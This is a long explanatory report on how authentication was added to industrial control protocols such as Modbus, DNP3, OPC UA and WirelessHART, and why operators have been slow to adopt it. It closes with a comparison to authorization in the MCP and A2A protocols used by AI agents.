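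The latest published edition was therefore still the one from 2012, which includes the user authentication that the bulletin withdrew. Meanwhile, DNP3 continued to gain new uses, and the IEEE had by then released 1815.2, a standard for controlling solar installations, batteries and similar equipment through DNP3. Thibodeau (2026), in *IEEE PSCC Update*, reports that work on an amendment to 1815.2 began immediately after its publication, in response to comments from the first companies to implement it.

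### Modbus inside TLS

The Modbus Organization published its secure version of Modbus/TCP in 2018. Its revised text, *MODBUS/TCP Security* (2021), forbids any change to the Modbus message, so the twelve-byte request for the tank level is unchanged and still has no field for the sender. Only the connection changes. It now uses TLS, as a secure website does to send ordinary web pages.

Suppose the tank's controller and its client, the control room's computer, both support the secure version.

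1. The client connects to port 802 on the controller. A port is a number that tells a machine which of its services a connection is for, and ordinary Modbus/TCP uses port 502.
2. The controller sends its certificate and asks for the client's. If the client has none, the controller must end the connection.
3. Each side verifies the other's certificate and checks that nobody has revoked it.
4. The two sides agree on keys for the session, then exchange ordinary Modbus requests and replies inside the protected connection.

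With TLS, a command still takes two Modbus messages. The extra work comes when the connection opens, and a client that reconnects can avoid most of it by resuming an earlier session. TLS also prevents replay attacks.

Because the secure and old versions use separate ports, a firewall can easily allow the first and block the second. But the specification does not require a controller that offers the secure port, 802, to close the old one, 502. An owner may leave both open during a long changeover, and a stranger who can reach the controller can then send commands through the old port.

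The client's certificate can also contain a role, a short text label such as "Operator". The controller reads the role when the connection opens. For each later request, it checks the role against a set of rules to decide whether the client may carry out that function, a check that ordinary Modbus lacks.

The specification standardises where the role appears in the certificate, but leaves most of the permission system to each manufacturer:

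- Checking roles is a recommendation (SHOULD), so a controller can authenticate its clients and then let all of them do everything.
- The manufacturer designs the check and the format of the rules. The owner fills in the rules and must be able to change them.
- There is no common list of roles, so "Operator" can mean different things on two controllers.
- If a certificate has no role, the controller passes an empty role to its own check. The specification does not require the check to refuse it.

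A certificate can hold only one role. If a control program uses one certificate for controllers from three manufacturers, that role has to make sense on all three, and someone has to write the rules three times in three formats. A mistake in one set may be hard to notice, because a controller returns the same "illegal function" error whether the client lacks permission or the controller lacks the function. In MCP, by contrast, the server's refusal can name the missing scope.

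The owner also has to set up a PKI, which the specification does not cover. Encryption is optional. Without it, the two sides use a form of TLS that authenticates messages but leaves them readable, so monitoring equipment can still inspect the commands.

Certificates avoid part of the problem that led to TB2019-001. The controller checks the client's identity without holding the client's secret key, so it cannot impersonate the client elsewhere. But the certificate normally belongs to the control room's computer, so the controller receives the same certificate whoever is using that computer. Once the connection is open, TLS protects commands with session keys that both sides share, so a stored command carries no signature that an investigator could check later. The specification has no logging requirements.

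Similar methods protect other industrial protocols. The IEC 62351 standards for power grids use TLS for some protocols and challenge and reply for others, including IEC 60870-5-104, which Industroyer could imitate in Kyiv. CIP Security adds TLS and a related protocol to EtherNet/IP, which many Rockwell controllers use. BACnet/SC gives building systems TLS connections with certificates at both ends, normally through a central hub.

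### Gateways and the last stretch of cable

TLS does not help a controller on a serial line, and a security specification for serial Modbus was still a draft in December 2025. TLS also does not help a controller whose processor cannot run it or whose manufacturer no longer issues updates. The owner of such equipment can put a gateway in front of it. The gateway accepts the secure connection, checks the client's certificate and role, and passes the plain Modbus request to the controller. The gateway is simple to build because Modbus Security left the request unchanged. Sharif's gateway for AI agents works on the same principle but uses a signature on each command instead of a TLS connection.

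Messages between the gateway and the controller have no protection. If that connection is a metre of cable in a locked cabinet, an intruder has to break in to use it, and the assumption that Modbus's designers made in 1979 is reasonable again. If it is a radio link or a network shared with other equipment, anyone who reaches it can command the controller directly. Those commands would bypass the gateway, so it could neither block nor record them. A forgotten modem on the controller would also let commands bypass the gateway.

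The designers of DNP3 Secure Authentication anticipated this. They noted that DNP3 messages often cross from one kind of network to another, for example from an internet connection to a serial line, so they put the authentication code inside the message to survive the crossing. A device that only converts between the two networks needs no key, and the outstation checks the code itself. This works only if the outstation can calculate the code, which the oldest ones cannot.

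The authentication also does not extend through a data concentrator, a device that collects readings from many outstations and presents them to the control room as if it were a single outstation. The concentrator acts as the master to the equipment below it and answers that equipment's challenges with its own keys. The outstation at the tank therefore authenticates only the concentrator and has to trust it to pass on only genuine commands.

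Another option is to protect the serial line itself by putting a "bump in the wire" device at each end, which adds cryptography to everything passing between them. In March, the IEEE (2026) published standard 1711.1, which provides integrity and, if the owner wants it, confidentiality for serial links in substations. Where separate devices are used, only the short cables between them and the equipment remain unprotected.

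A gateway also makes access control and logging depend on one device. The controller accepts every command the gateway sends, so an attacker who takes over the gateway can send any command the controller supports, whatever role the gateway's rules would have required. A controller that keeps its own log will record the gateway as the source of every command, so if the gateway's log is lost, nobody can work out which client requested a command.

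## Why are the secure versions still so little used?

DNP3 has had authentication since 2007 and Modbus since 2018, but few operators use it. The US agency CISA asked operators why in a study published in February 2026. They mostly cited cost, the risk of interrupting a working process, and the work of managing keys and certificates. Their answers fit a general pattern in how networks move, or fail to move, from one protocol to another.

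### What scans can count

The best measurement comes from *Missed Opportunities* (Dahlmanns, Lohmöller et al., 2022). Between April and July 2021, the researchers scanned the whole IPv4 address space, about 3.7 billion addresses, for ten industrial protocols and their TLS versions. They found 30,083 hosts that answered in Modbus, none of which offered Modbus inside TLS. Of 503 DNP3 hosts, five offered TLS, and three of those were test installations. Across all the older protocols that had gained TLS later, 0.4% of hosts offered it.

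A correctly configured Modbus Security controller would have rejected the researchers' self-signed certificate. They recorded such rejections separately and found none on the two Modbus ports. At most 138 hosts on those ports broke off the TLS connection for some other, unclear reason. The true number of secure Modbus controllers on the internet may therefore have been slightly above zero, but it cannot have been large.

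The scan is weaker evidence about private networks. A utility careful enough to install Modbus Security probably also keeps its controllers off the internet, so the scan would miss them. The scan also checked only for TLS, so it could not have detected DNP3 Secure Authentication, which works inside DNP3's own messages.

Nobody appears to have published a count of DNP3 Secure Authentication installations, so the remaining evidence is testimony. Some utilities, mostly in the water industry, had installed version 2 by about 2013. Santander Pelaez (2014) reported in *Looking for malicious traffic in electrical SCADA networks* that the chair of DNP3's technical committee remarked in April 2014 on the very slow adoption of version 5. Version 5 had been a standard for only 18 months by then, so slow adoption was not very surprising, but CISA described much the same situation 12 years later.

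### The CISA interviews

CISA published *Barriers to Secure OT Communication: Why Johnny Can't Authenticate* on 10 February 2026, after working with equipment manufacturers and standards bodies on the study. According to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, the agency's researchers interviewed owners and operators in five sectors: water and wastewater, transportation, chemicals, energy, and food and agriculture. WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026) explains that the interviewers wanted to learn what motivates operators to secure their communications and what stops them. Interviews can reveal operators' reasons but cannot establish how common each one is.

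The operators were most interested in message signing, CISA's term for protection that provides both authentication and integrity checks, because it would stop an intruder from impersonating a device or forging a command. But the work and expense of getting it put them off.

Upgrading a component to support secure communication could cost as much as the original component. Some manufacturers also charged a licence fee to enable the secure mode, a practice that GovWin IQ's *Contractor Implications of CISA’s OT Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) singles out as a documented barrier. Operators then had to pay for training and certificate management, and sometimes for hardware fast enough for the cryptography. One owner had to remove an entire installation after the supplier of its proprietary system went out of business.

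Operators found these costs less predictable and harder to justify than those of continuous monitoring or of segmentation, which means dividing a network so that traffic cannot pass freely between its parts. Their preference is understandable, since one firewall can protect a whole site regardless of how old its controllers are. But segmentation again assumes a private line, and that assumption failed at the second Polish heating plant. CISA also warns that attackers, including groups working for the Chinese state, have repeatedly reached American field networks that were supposedly segmented.

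### Three milliseconds

Operators also feared that security would slow their equipment down. IEC 61850, a family of standards for substations, allows some protection messages at most 3 milliseconds from end to end. Operators doubted that a device with a weak processor could sign and check a message in that time. Dragos had raised a similar concern in a 2021 white paper, asking whether the general use of cryptography in energy systems "does more harm than it does good". Its example was the protective relay, which detects electrical faults and has to act within milliseconds.

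The objection is serious for protection messages, but it does not apply to most Modbus and DNP3 traffic. A master that requests a tank level every few seconds can wait a little longer for the answer. Shared keys, which DNP3 Secure Authentication was designed to use by default, also often need hundreds of times less processing power than public-key methods, according to the *DNP3 (IEEE Std 1815) Secure Authentication Implementation and Migration Guide* (2014) from EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry. An operator still cannot tell in advance how a particular device will perform unless its manufacturer publishes test results, and CISA now asks manufacturers to do so.

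Slow field links also raised concerns about bandwidth, mainly because of encryption. DNP3 Secure Authentication and Modbus Security both let operators sign messages without encrypting them, but many operators assumed that secure communication meant encrypting everything. They expected that they would no longer be able to read their own traffic, which they need to do when they monitor a process or look for a fault.

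The standards bodies are partly to blame for this confusion. IEC 62351-3, the standard for using TLS in power systems, once required devices to reject connections without encryption. EPRI noted in 2014 that the newest edition had dropped this rule because utilities might otherwise be unable to use their ordinary test equipment. An engineer who had learned the earlier edition would have had good reason to think that TLS made traffic unreadable.

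### Keys and certificates that nobody owns

Most of the operators found it difficult to set up and maintain a PKI and needed help from an outside company. Responsibility inside the organisation was also unclear. Operations staff manage the field devices and a security team manages the PKI, but neither group is always fully responsible for renewing the certificate inside a controller.

Operators worried that if nobody renewed a certificate and it expired, the receiving device would discard a critical safety message, such as the command to close the water tank's inlet valve before the tank overflows. Some considered leaving expiry checks off at first and tightening them as they gained confidence.

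The power industry's TLS rules already contained a reasonable compromise in 2014. As EPRI describes them, a device must end a connection if the other side's certificate has been revoked, but not merely because it has expired. A joint guide for buyers from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends certificates that "fail loudly", for example on expiry, so that staff notice. If devices accept expired certificates, a thief can keep using a stolen key until somebody discovers the theft and revokes the certificate.

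Utilities can avoid certificates by using DNP3 with keys that technicians install by hand. EPRI called the cost of doing this at every site in a typical system "prohibitive" and recommended version 5's optional remote method instead. The companies that tested the remote method in 2014 themselves had to design much of the connection between the central key authority and the master.

The same trial gives some idea of how far the technology itself was to blame. Eleven suppliers tested their DNP3 products together for three days and successfully completed 162 of 192 planned scenarios. They found two incompatibilities and three programming errors. Products from different companies could thus authenticate each other's messages two years after version 5 became a standard, at least with the suppliers' own engineers present. The trial could not show whether a utility's ordinary staff could run such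 a system for decades, and most of CISA's findings concern the work of running it.

CISA recommends that operators start by signing messages without encrypting them or discarding those that fail the signature check. It suggests beginning with remote access, links between networks, and uploads of new software or control logic. Because messages that fail the check still go through, operators need not fear that it will block a safety message. But a forged command also still takes effect, and the check can only alert someone to it. Operators get the full benefit only when they later start discarding messages that fail, and they may be tempted to put that off.

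### Buyers and suppliers wait for each other

Soon after the first version 5 products came out in early 2013, DNP3's technical chair told NIST, the US standards agency, that suppliers left out security features partly because customers did not request them, while customers did not request features that suppliers did not offer. Many users did not know that DNP3 had authentication and were looking for separate devices to protect their links. The chair urged utilities to include authentication in their purchasing requirements, and expected most of the market to follow once enough buyers insisted on it.

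*Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017) gives a more general account of this problem. Thaler edited it for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises on the long-term design of the internet. A transition is easiest when everyone who pays for it also benefits, even if nobody else changes. Often the benefits exceed the costs only after many others have changed, and in that case it makes sense for everyone to wait.

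Industrial operators face both difficulties. They bear the cost and operational risk "long after the standards committee has finished its work" (Industrial News, *CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators*, 2026), but other people suffer much of the harm from an attack, such as the residents of Lviv who lost their heating. A manufacturer that adds authentication also gains little if its customers' other equipment cannot use it.

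Workarounds make it easier to put off replacing an old protocol. Thaler's example is IPv6, the version of the Internet Protocol meant to replace IPv4, which has a limited supply of addresses. IPv6 was still only partly in use 21 years after its publication. One reason was that network owners had found ways to share and conserve IPv4 addresses, which kept IPv4 working well enough. Segmentation and gateways probably have a similar effect on Modbus. They make the old protocol less dangerous, which is worth doing, but they also weaken the case for replacing it.

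Regulators could push operators toward the secure versions by making insecurity expensive. In 2014, however, the mandatory North American security rules for electricity covered only the bulk transmission system, as EPRI pointed out, and many DNP3 installations were in local distribution networks. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that an industry coalition asked CISA for binding rules on OT in October 2026, after attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states. The proposal covers equipment that federal agencies own, so it would not directly bind a town's water utility.

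Rules alone may also achieve little. Belgium and Singapore required private companies to support IPv6, and South Korea and Japan offered tax incentives, but Thaler concludes that few of these measures were strong enough to drive significant use.

### Twenty years of fallback

A protocol can be replaced either on a "flag day", when everyone switches at once, or through coexistence, where the old and new versions run side by side until nobody needs the old one. Thaler considers a flag day impractical when many parties are involved. But during coexistence, people may install more of the old equipment, which makes the eventual change harder. An attacker can also choose the weaker version, or pretend not to support the stronger one.

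Suppose the water utility has one master and 200 outstations, none with authentication. If it upgrades the master immediately and replaces ten outstations a year with models that support authentication, the overlap between old and new outstations will last 20 years.

| Years since the start | Outstations with authentication | Outstations without |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 5 | 50 | 150 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
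| 15 | 150 | 50 |
| 19 | 190 | 10 |
| 20 | 200 | 0 |

The master must keep an insecure fallback for 20 years, or it would lose contact with the outstations that the utility has not yet replaced. Each new outstation is safer as soon as it is installed, if the utility sets it to reject commands without a valid code. But the utility cannot block all unauthenticated commands on its network, because the old outstations still rely on them. After 19 years, ten outstations still accept commands from anyone who can reach them.

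If the utility keeps buying the old type of outstation for another five years, the changeover takes 25 years. It can shorten the changeover by upgrading the software on some existing outstations, because DNP3 Secure Authentication needs no special hardware. If 100 of the outstations had enough processing power for an upgrade in the first year, the utility could replace the other 100 in ten years. However, EPRI cautions that utilities update such software infrequently and only after long planning, because they invest so heavily in testing it.

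CISA expects that equipment on sale today will need new cryptographic methods, designed to resist quantum computers, within its working life. The utility in the example could therefore face a second changeover before it completes the first, unless its new outstations can accept new algorithms through a software update.

### Room for later additions

Backward compatibility helped Modbus and DNP3 spread, and it also helps keep the old versions in use. DNP3's insecure fallback lets a utility add authentication gradually without losing contact with its old equipment, but it also means that nothing forces the utility to finish adding it.

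Protocol designers often include extension points, places in a message where later versions can add something, to prepare for change. Thomson and Pauly (2021), in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*, argue that this is not enough. Programmers test what they use, so if no message has ever contained anything unusual in a certain field, some products will crash or disconnect when one finally does. The longer such products stay in service, the harder the fault is to correct. Thomson and Pauly mainly recommend using the extension points regularly from the beginning.

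Thomson and Pauly give an example from the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. Some DNS servers could not handle messages with a newer extension, so the software that queried them tried again without it. This fallback kept everything working but left the extension disabled for those servers. The extension's supporters removed the fallback on an agreed date in 2019, after what Thomson and Pauly call "an enormous coordination effort". A small number of servers became unreachable for most users. A utility could hardly accept losing contact with even a small number of its pumping stations.

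Another of Thaler's examples, Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN), is more encouraging. ECN lets network equipment signal that a link is overloaded before it has to discard data. It works only if both ends and the equipment between them support it, and early attempts to use it in the 2000s crashed some home routers. Makers of server software then began to support ECN by default whenever the other side requested it, which carried almost no risk. Support among the million most popular web servers rose from near zero in 2008 to 65% in late 2014.

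Controller manufacturers could include authentication in every product at no extra charge, so that it is ready when the master supports it. CISA goes further and advises manufacturers to turn secure communication on by default. A separate licence fee discourages adoption, because each buyer must pay for a feature that may be of no use until the rest of the system supports it.

### What one side could add alone

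The history of Modbus and DNP3 suggests a distinction between protections that one side could add alone and those that required both ends to change together. Neither CISA nor Thaler draws this inference.

| Protection | Who has to change | Experience with Modbus and DNP3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sender identity | The sender must supply proof and the receiver must check it | Available since 2007 in DNP3 and 2018 in Modbus, but little used |
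| Authority passed through an intermediary | The original sender, the intermediary and the final receiver | DNP3's user authentication stayed in the standard for years, then its committee withdrew it |
| Refusal of unauthenticated messages | The receiver, after every legitimate sender has changed | Old and secure versions can run side by side indefinitely |
| Lists of approved addresses, firewalls | The receiver's owner | Possible with the original Modbus/TCP |
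| Limits that apply to every sender, such as read-only access | The receiver's owner | Possible with a filter in front of an old controller |
| A log of commands received | The receiver's owner | Possible, but the log cannot reliably identify the sender |

Authenticating a sender requires support at both ends, because the sender must be able to prove its identity, sometimes by answering a challenge, and the receiver must be able to check that proof. A gateway can do this on behalf of one end, but the link from the gateway to the controller remains unauthenticated.

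Passing authority through an intermediary was harder still, because three parties had to change. The shift engineer would have had to sign each command personally, the master to pass the signature on intact, and the outstation to check it. DNP3's user authentication, since withdrawn, did not have users sign commands personally.

Refusing unauthenticated messages may take only a single setting on the outstation, but an operator who turns it on too early locks out a legitimate master that can't yet authenticate. The operator has to wait for the slowest participant to upgrade, which is why the fallback in the example lasts 20 years.

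The protections that one side could add alone were useful, and some would have stopped the attacks in Poland and Minnesota. But none of them proves who sent a command, so they are often weaker substitutes for the protections that both sides must add. Sender identity is the most valuable of these protections to have early, because once a receiver can authenticate its senders, its owner can add finer permissions and better logs without waiting for the other side.

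An empty field reserved for identity would not be an adequate substitute. Thaler cites the original "security" field in SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, as a feature that designers included before they understood how anyone would use it, and that later caused problems.

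## Did protocols with security from the start do better?

If Modbus and DNP3 are insecure mainly because authentication came late, protocols that had it from the first version should be much more secure. Two industrial protocols from the 2000s allow a rough test. OPC UA, which connects controllers to control rooms and business software, came with a full set of protections, but owners can turn them off. It has done better than Modbus, but much less well than its design would suggest. WirelessHART, which connects sensors by radio, doesn't let owners turn off the protections it came with. It has probably done better than OPC UA, although the evidence is thinner.

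### Three security modes and a user login

OPC UA appeared in 2008, and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has examined its design and judged it secure. Suppose the controller at the water utility's tank is an OPC UA server and the control room's computer is its client:

1. The client asks the server for its endpoints, the connections it offers, each with its own security settings.
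2. The client chooses an endpoint and opens a channel. In a secure mode, the two programs exchange certificates, and each checks the other's against a list that an administrator maintains.
3. The client logs in a user with a password, a certificate or a token. If the server allows anonymous access, the client can skip this step.
4. The client reads the tank level or sends a command, within the limits the server sets for that user.

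The endpoint's security mode determines how the channel protects messages.

| Mode | Protection |
|---|---|
| None | No protection |
| Sign | Authentication and integrity, but anyone on the line can read the messages |
| SignAndEncrypt | Authentication, integrity and confidentiality |

The channel identifies the program and the login identifies the user, so a server can have one check without the other. For example, it might require encrypted messages but still allow anonymous users.

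The OPC Foundation's current OPC UA specification requires products to include certain security features and says that the security option "None" "shall be disabled by default". It leaves each site to decide which features to use. *Assessing the Security of OPC UA Deployments* (2020) described the protocol as "not secure by default" and warned that several setup guides could lead to insecure installations.

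### What scans of OPC UA found

In the first large measurement of OPC UA servers, *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA*, Dahlmanns, Lohmöller and colleagues (2020) scanned the whole IPv4 address space every week from February to August 2020. Their last scan found 1,114 servers, and 92% had at least one deficiency. That share barely changed over the seven months.

The faults counted in the 92% vary widely in severity. At the serious end, 270 servers offered only None, and 493 let the researchers in without a login. On a third of these open servers, an anonymous user could change more than a tenth of the stored values, although judging by their names, none of the functions would move a machine directly. Another 280 servers offered nothing better than outdated cryptography, which is weak but still much harder to get past than no protection. Only 16 servers required up-to-date methods.

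Even so, 844 of the 1,114 servers offered at least one mode with authentication, while the same research group's 2021 scan found no Modbus host that offered TLS. Internet scans overrepresent careless owners of both protocols' equipment, so the comparison is more reliable than either figure alone. Because OPC UA had security built in early, most owners already had it in their equipment and could turn it on by changing settings, provided their clients supported it.

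A newer scan shows no sign of improvement. Pinto, in *OPC UA Exposure Snapshot*, reports a year of observations by the security company Bitsight.

| | August 2020 | June 2024 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers found | 1,114 | 14,220 |
| Offered only None | 270 (24%) | 3,229 of the 11,206 that listed their modes (29%) |
| Allowed anonymous access | 493 (44%) | 7,358 (52%) |

The two scans differ too much to show that security got worse. Bitsight counted devices over a whole year, and about 800 of them ran open-source software that researchers often use for tests and decoys. The 2020 figures also leave out directory servers, which only point clients to other servers, and Pinto does not mention excluding these. Pinto overstates the problem by saying that 80% of devices "transmit data in plaintext". That figure counts every server that offers None, including those that also offer a secure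 mode.

Bitsight also checked whether the 7,358 open servers had OPC UA's audit feature turned on. It was on in 375 and off in 4,513, and the rest gave no answer.

### Owners keep the settings they receive

The 2021 scan by Dahlmanns and colleagues also found TLS available on 7.2% of hosts whose protocols had security from the start, against 0.4% of hosts whose protocols had security added later. Almost all of this difference comes from two protocols, MQTT and AMQP, which pass messages through a central program called a broker. CoAP, a protocol for very small devices, also had security from the start, but only 76 of about 420,000 CoAP hosts offered TLS. OPC UA counted as zero because it normally uses its own secure channel instead of TLS.

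One retrofit, TLS for EtherNet/IP, did nearly as well as the newer designs. About 6% of EtherNet/IP hosts offered it, and all of those hosts appeared to run the same Rockwell Automation product. They accepted only strong encryption methods, probably because Rockwell had chosen the settings.

Manufacturers' choices can also weaken security. Of the hosts that offered TLS, 42% had a security deficiency, most often a private key that other owners might also hold. The developers of one broker program had published example certificates with their private keys, and 6,858 hosts in 348 networks were using those certificates. Anyone who downloaded the examples could impersonate these hosts.

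The 2020 scan had found a similar case in OPC UA, where 385 servers shared one manufacturer's certificate. The manufacturer told Dahlmanns and colleagues that distributors or operators had not read or understood the manual, and it sent a warning to all its customers. Three months later, the researchers saw no change.

The pattern extends beyond factories. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026) tested software for exchanging medical images and found that most products support encryption but start without it. *Exposed by Design* (2026) attributes missing authentication in MCP to how easy it is to start a server without it.

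A manufacturer can also remove the insecure choice, None. ABB's OPC UA server for its IRC5 robots supports only Sign and SignAndEncrypt. In a forum thread, *IRC 5 OPC UA Server turn message encryption off*, a user whose client could not encrypt asked how to turn the protection off. Such requests give manufacturers a reason to keep None, since without it a customer may be unable to connect an old client.

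### WirelessHART and its wired parent

HART carries digital messages over the same wires as a sensor's analog signal. WirelessHART, which joined the HART standard in June 2007, carries them by radio. Its security "is built in and cannot be disabled", according to Cobb, Rotvold and Potter (2010), in *WirelessHART Security Overview*. If the utility adds a wireless level sensor to its tank, the sensor joins the network as follows:

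1. A technician connects a cable and writes a join key into the sensor. No HART command can read the key back.
2. The sensor encrypts its request to join with this key.
3. The network can hold the sensor in quarantine, where it communicates only with the program that manages the network. The operator sees the sensor's manufacturer, model and name, and can refuse it.
4. After admission, the sensor receives its other keys in encrypted messages. One key, which the whole network shares, authenticates messages as devices relay them. Other keys belong to a single pair of devices and encrypt the contents.

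*Robust Security Designed into WirelessHART* (Boyes and Pratt, 2013) calculates that a network of 20 sensors needs about 101 keys, one shared and five for each sensor. Software distributes all of them except perhaps the join keys, so technicians don't have to install most of the keys by hand.

Compulsory security still left gaps. A site may use the same join key for every sensor. The designers chose not to standardise security between the gateway and the computers that use its data, because they thought methods for ordinary networks were changing too quickly. *Vulnerabilities and Attacks Against Industrial Control Systems and Critical Infrastructures* (2021) cites earlier researchers who criticised the lack of guidance for this wired part of the network. A 2020 revision of HART addressed the gap by requiring "always-on" security for HART messages over IP networks, as Control Global's *Secure,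 scalable device integration* explains.

Wired HART still depends on isolation. *Secure Deployment of Industrial Communication Protocols* (2026), by FieldComm Group, ODVA, OPC Foundation and PROFIBUS & PROFINET International, recommends confining HART and similar wired protocols to as small a network as feasible. The earlier assumption of a private line is now an explicit condition of use.

The evidence for WirelessHART comes mostly from people with a stake in it. Cobb, Rotvold and Potter worked for Emerson, which sells the equipment, and Pratt was chief engineer of the foundation behind the standard. Researchers cannot check their account with internet scans, because the sensors do not use internet protocols and a network usually extends only a few hundred metres. As a result, outsiders cannot tell how many sites use a single join key.

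### Compulsion, radio or a fresh start?

At least three differences could explain why WirelessHART is more secure than wired HART: its protection is compulsory, the risk of radio is obvious, and its first networks had no older wireless sensors to support.

WirelessHART's designers probably made security compulsory because the protocol runs over radio. The same organisation left wired HART to rely on isolation, and the four standards bodies now say that wireless versions need protection similar to that of protocols on Ethernet. But radio does not fully explain the choice, because utilities also ran Modbus and DNP3 over radio links without authentication. The WirelessHART designers also worked decades after Modbus appeared, had demanding customers and could learn from earlier wireless protocols such as Zigbee.

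Requiring security was practical because WirelessHART was new, so a ban on unprotected messages disconnected no existing wireless sensors. Owners of wired HART devices could still connect them through adapters, according to *Internet of Things-aided Smart Grid* (2017). The adapter handles security on the radio side, much as a gateway does for an old Modbus controller.

A fresh start seems to achieve little when security is optional. In *Unconsidered Installations*, Dahlmanns, Heidenreich and colleagues (2024) looked for devices on IPv6, where they thought installations might be newer and better maintained. They found 6,658 that used OPC UA, MQTT, AMQP or CoAP. Only 6.2% used TLS and 39% had access control, much the same as on the older IPv4 internet.

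The most likely explanation is therefore that radio gave the designers a reason to make security compulsory, and the absence of older wireless equipment allowed them to do so. A single case is not enough to show how much each factor contributed.

### The case for a light first version

A serious argument against demanding more security at the start is that the protocol may then lose to a simpler rival. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (RFC 5218; Thaler and Aboba, 2008) examined eight cases from the history of the internet. It found that protocols succeeded mainly when they met a real need and benefited early users before everyone else had adopted them. Security did not significantly affect initial success, partly because attackers often take an interest in a protocol only once it is widely used.

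The early web protocol, HTTP, sent passwords in readable form and offered no protection for credit card numbers, yet it spread quickly. RADIUS and TACACS+ were competing protocols for network logins. TACACS+ had the better design and supported encryption, but RADIUS won because its code and specification were freely available early on. Secure methods of logging in to remote computers were also less widely adopted when they required a key server or a public key infrastructure (PKI).

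The argument is strong when applied to Modbus. If Modicon had required cryptographic keys in 1979, customers might have bought a rival's controllers, and utilities today might have the same problem with a different protocol. An early security design can also be wrong. Wi-Fi's first encryption method, WEP, was badly flawed, and DNP3's committee had to withdraw the protocol's user authentication.

A protocol that succeeds without security leaves the problem of adding it later. Thaler and Aboba found that a successful protocol can survive its security flaws if later versions can correct them, as happened with Wi-Fi. They warn that flaws combined with limited extensibility tend to be "deadly", and give the example of early online games that failed because of cheating. Modbus had both faults but survived because its users were locked in. Players can abandon a game in an evening, but a utility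 would have to replace its controllers to abandon Modbus, so utilities kept using it despite its flaws.

The finding also does not show that security prevents adoption. SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, was designed for security and succeeded because it was easy to deploy. On the first connection, the user's computer could accept the server's key without any outside check. Experts criticised this "leap of faith", and the first version allowed impersonation by someone between the two computers. But SSH gave users much of the security benefit without a PKI, and its second version corrected several of the faults. WirelessHART also hid key management from users. According to Boyes and Pratt, by 2013 it had more than half the market for wireless sensor networks in process industries. Both protocols had compulsory or built-in security and were adopted quickly because that security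 took little work to set up.

### Optional, default and compulsory protection

These cases suggest that including security early helps but is not enough. Most OPC UA servers have authentication as a result, but many owners left it unused. A secure default should help, since owners often keep the settings they receive, but the direct evidence is limited to a few examples, such as Rockwell's 111 EtherNet/IP hosts. The Bitsight scan can't be used to judge OPC UA's rule that None should start disabled, because more than half of the devices with a usable build date were at least five years old, and an owner can turn None back on.

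The main evidence for compulsory security is WirelessHART, whose security nobody has measured at scale. Making security compulsory also seems easier when a protocol is new, before there is old equipment to disconnect. HART's 2020 rule for IP networks came later in the protocol's life, but it applies to new devices. For Ethernet protocols in general, FieldComm Group, ODVA, OPC Foundation and PROFIBUS & PROFINET International still allow a plant to disable some built-in security to communicate with older devices, if other safeguards reduce the risk.

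## What did MCP and A2A leave out of their first versions?

The first version of MCP had no standard authentication or authorization. Later versions added a method for both but kept it optional. A2A included authentication from its launch in April 2025, but version 1.0 still has no standard way to limit or trace the authority that one agent passes to another. The NSA and two groups of researchers examined these gaps in 2026.

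### MCP's five versions

The first version of MCP, dated 5 November 2024, left authentication and authorization out of the core specification. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024), the maintainers were considering how to add them, and clients and servers could agree on their own methods in the meantime. A server owner who wanted to check callers therefore had to devise a method and persuade every client's developers to support it.

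MCP gained a standard method less than five months later. DNP3 took 14 years from its public release to reach the same point, and Modbus took 39. The maintainers have since extended the method three times:

- 26 March 2025: They added an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog. Servers could also label a tool as read-only or destructive.
- 18 June 2025: MCP servers no longer had to issue tokens themselves. Parecki (2025) explains that a separate authorization server took over this job, which made MCP more compatible with existing OAuth systems. Clients now had to state which server each token was for, a rule that the Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog justifies as a way to keep tokens from malicious servers.
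- 25 November 2025: Clients could ask for further permissions as they needed them, according to the changelog for that version (Model Context Protocol (2025)). They could also identify themselves with a web address that leads to a description of the client.
- 28 July 2026: Clients had to check which authorization server had sent a reply, if the reply named one. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also forbids them to reuse one authorization server's credentials with another.

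*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) counts six changes to authorization in the July version and finds no new concepts among them. They mostly clarify how established OAuth practice applies when one client deals with many servers.

### One authorized request

*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes a desktop assistant whose user asks for a board presentation from the company's file store, an MCP server that the assistant has never contacted.

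1. The assistant requests the file without a token. The file store refuses and points to a document that lists the authorization servers it trusts.
2. The assistant chooses an authorization server from the list and looks up its addresses and features.
3. The assistant identifies itself, for example with a web address that leads to its description.
4. The user logs in at the authorization server and approves the request, which names the file store as the server the token is for. The authorization server returns a short-lived code.
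5. The assistant checks that the reply came from the authorization server it chose, then exchanges the code for a token. The exchange also requires a secret that only the assistant knows, so a thief cannot use the code alone.
6. The assistant repeats its original request with the token. The file store checks that the token names it as the recipient and returns the file.

The document in step 1 and the named recipient in step 4 date from June 2025, the web address in step 3 from November 2025, and the compulsory check in step 5 from July 2026.

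The file store may need a storage service that another company runs. It must not forward the assistant's token to that service and must obtain its own, so that a token goes no further than the user intended. The storage service therefore authenticates the file store and not the assistant, much as an outstation behind a data concentrator authenticates only the concentrator.

### What MCP still leaves optional

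Authorization has been OPTIONAL in the Model Context Protocol specification since March 2025. A server that runs on the user's own machine and exchanges messages directly with the host program SHOULD NOT use the OAuth method, and instead takes its credentials from its environment, such as a key in the computer's settings.

Even with authorization in place, MCP recommends several useful security measures but does not require them. Clients SHOULD request only the scopes they need. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) says that authorization servers SHOULD issue short-lived tokens.

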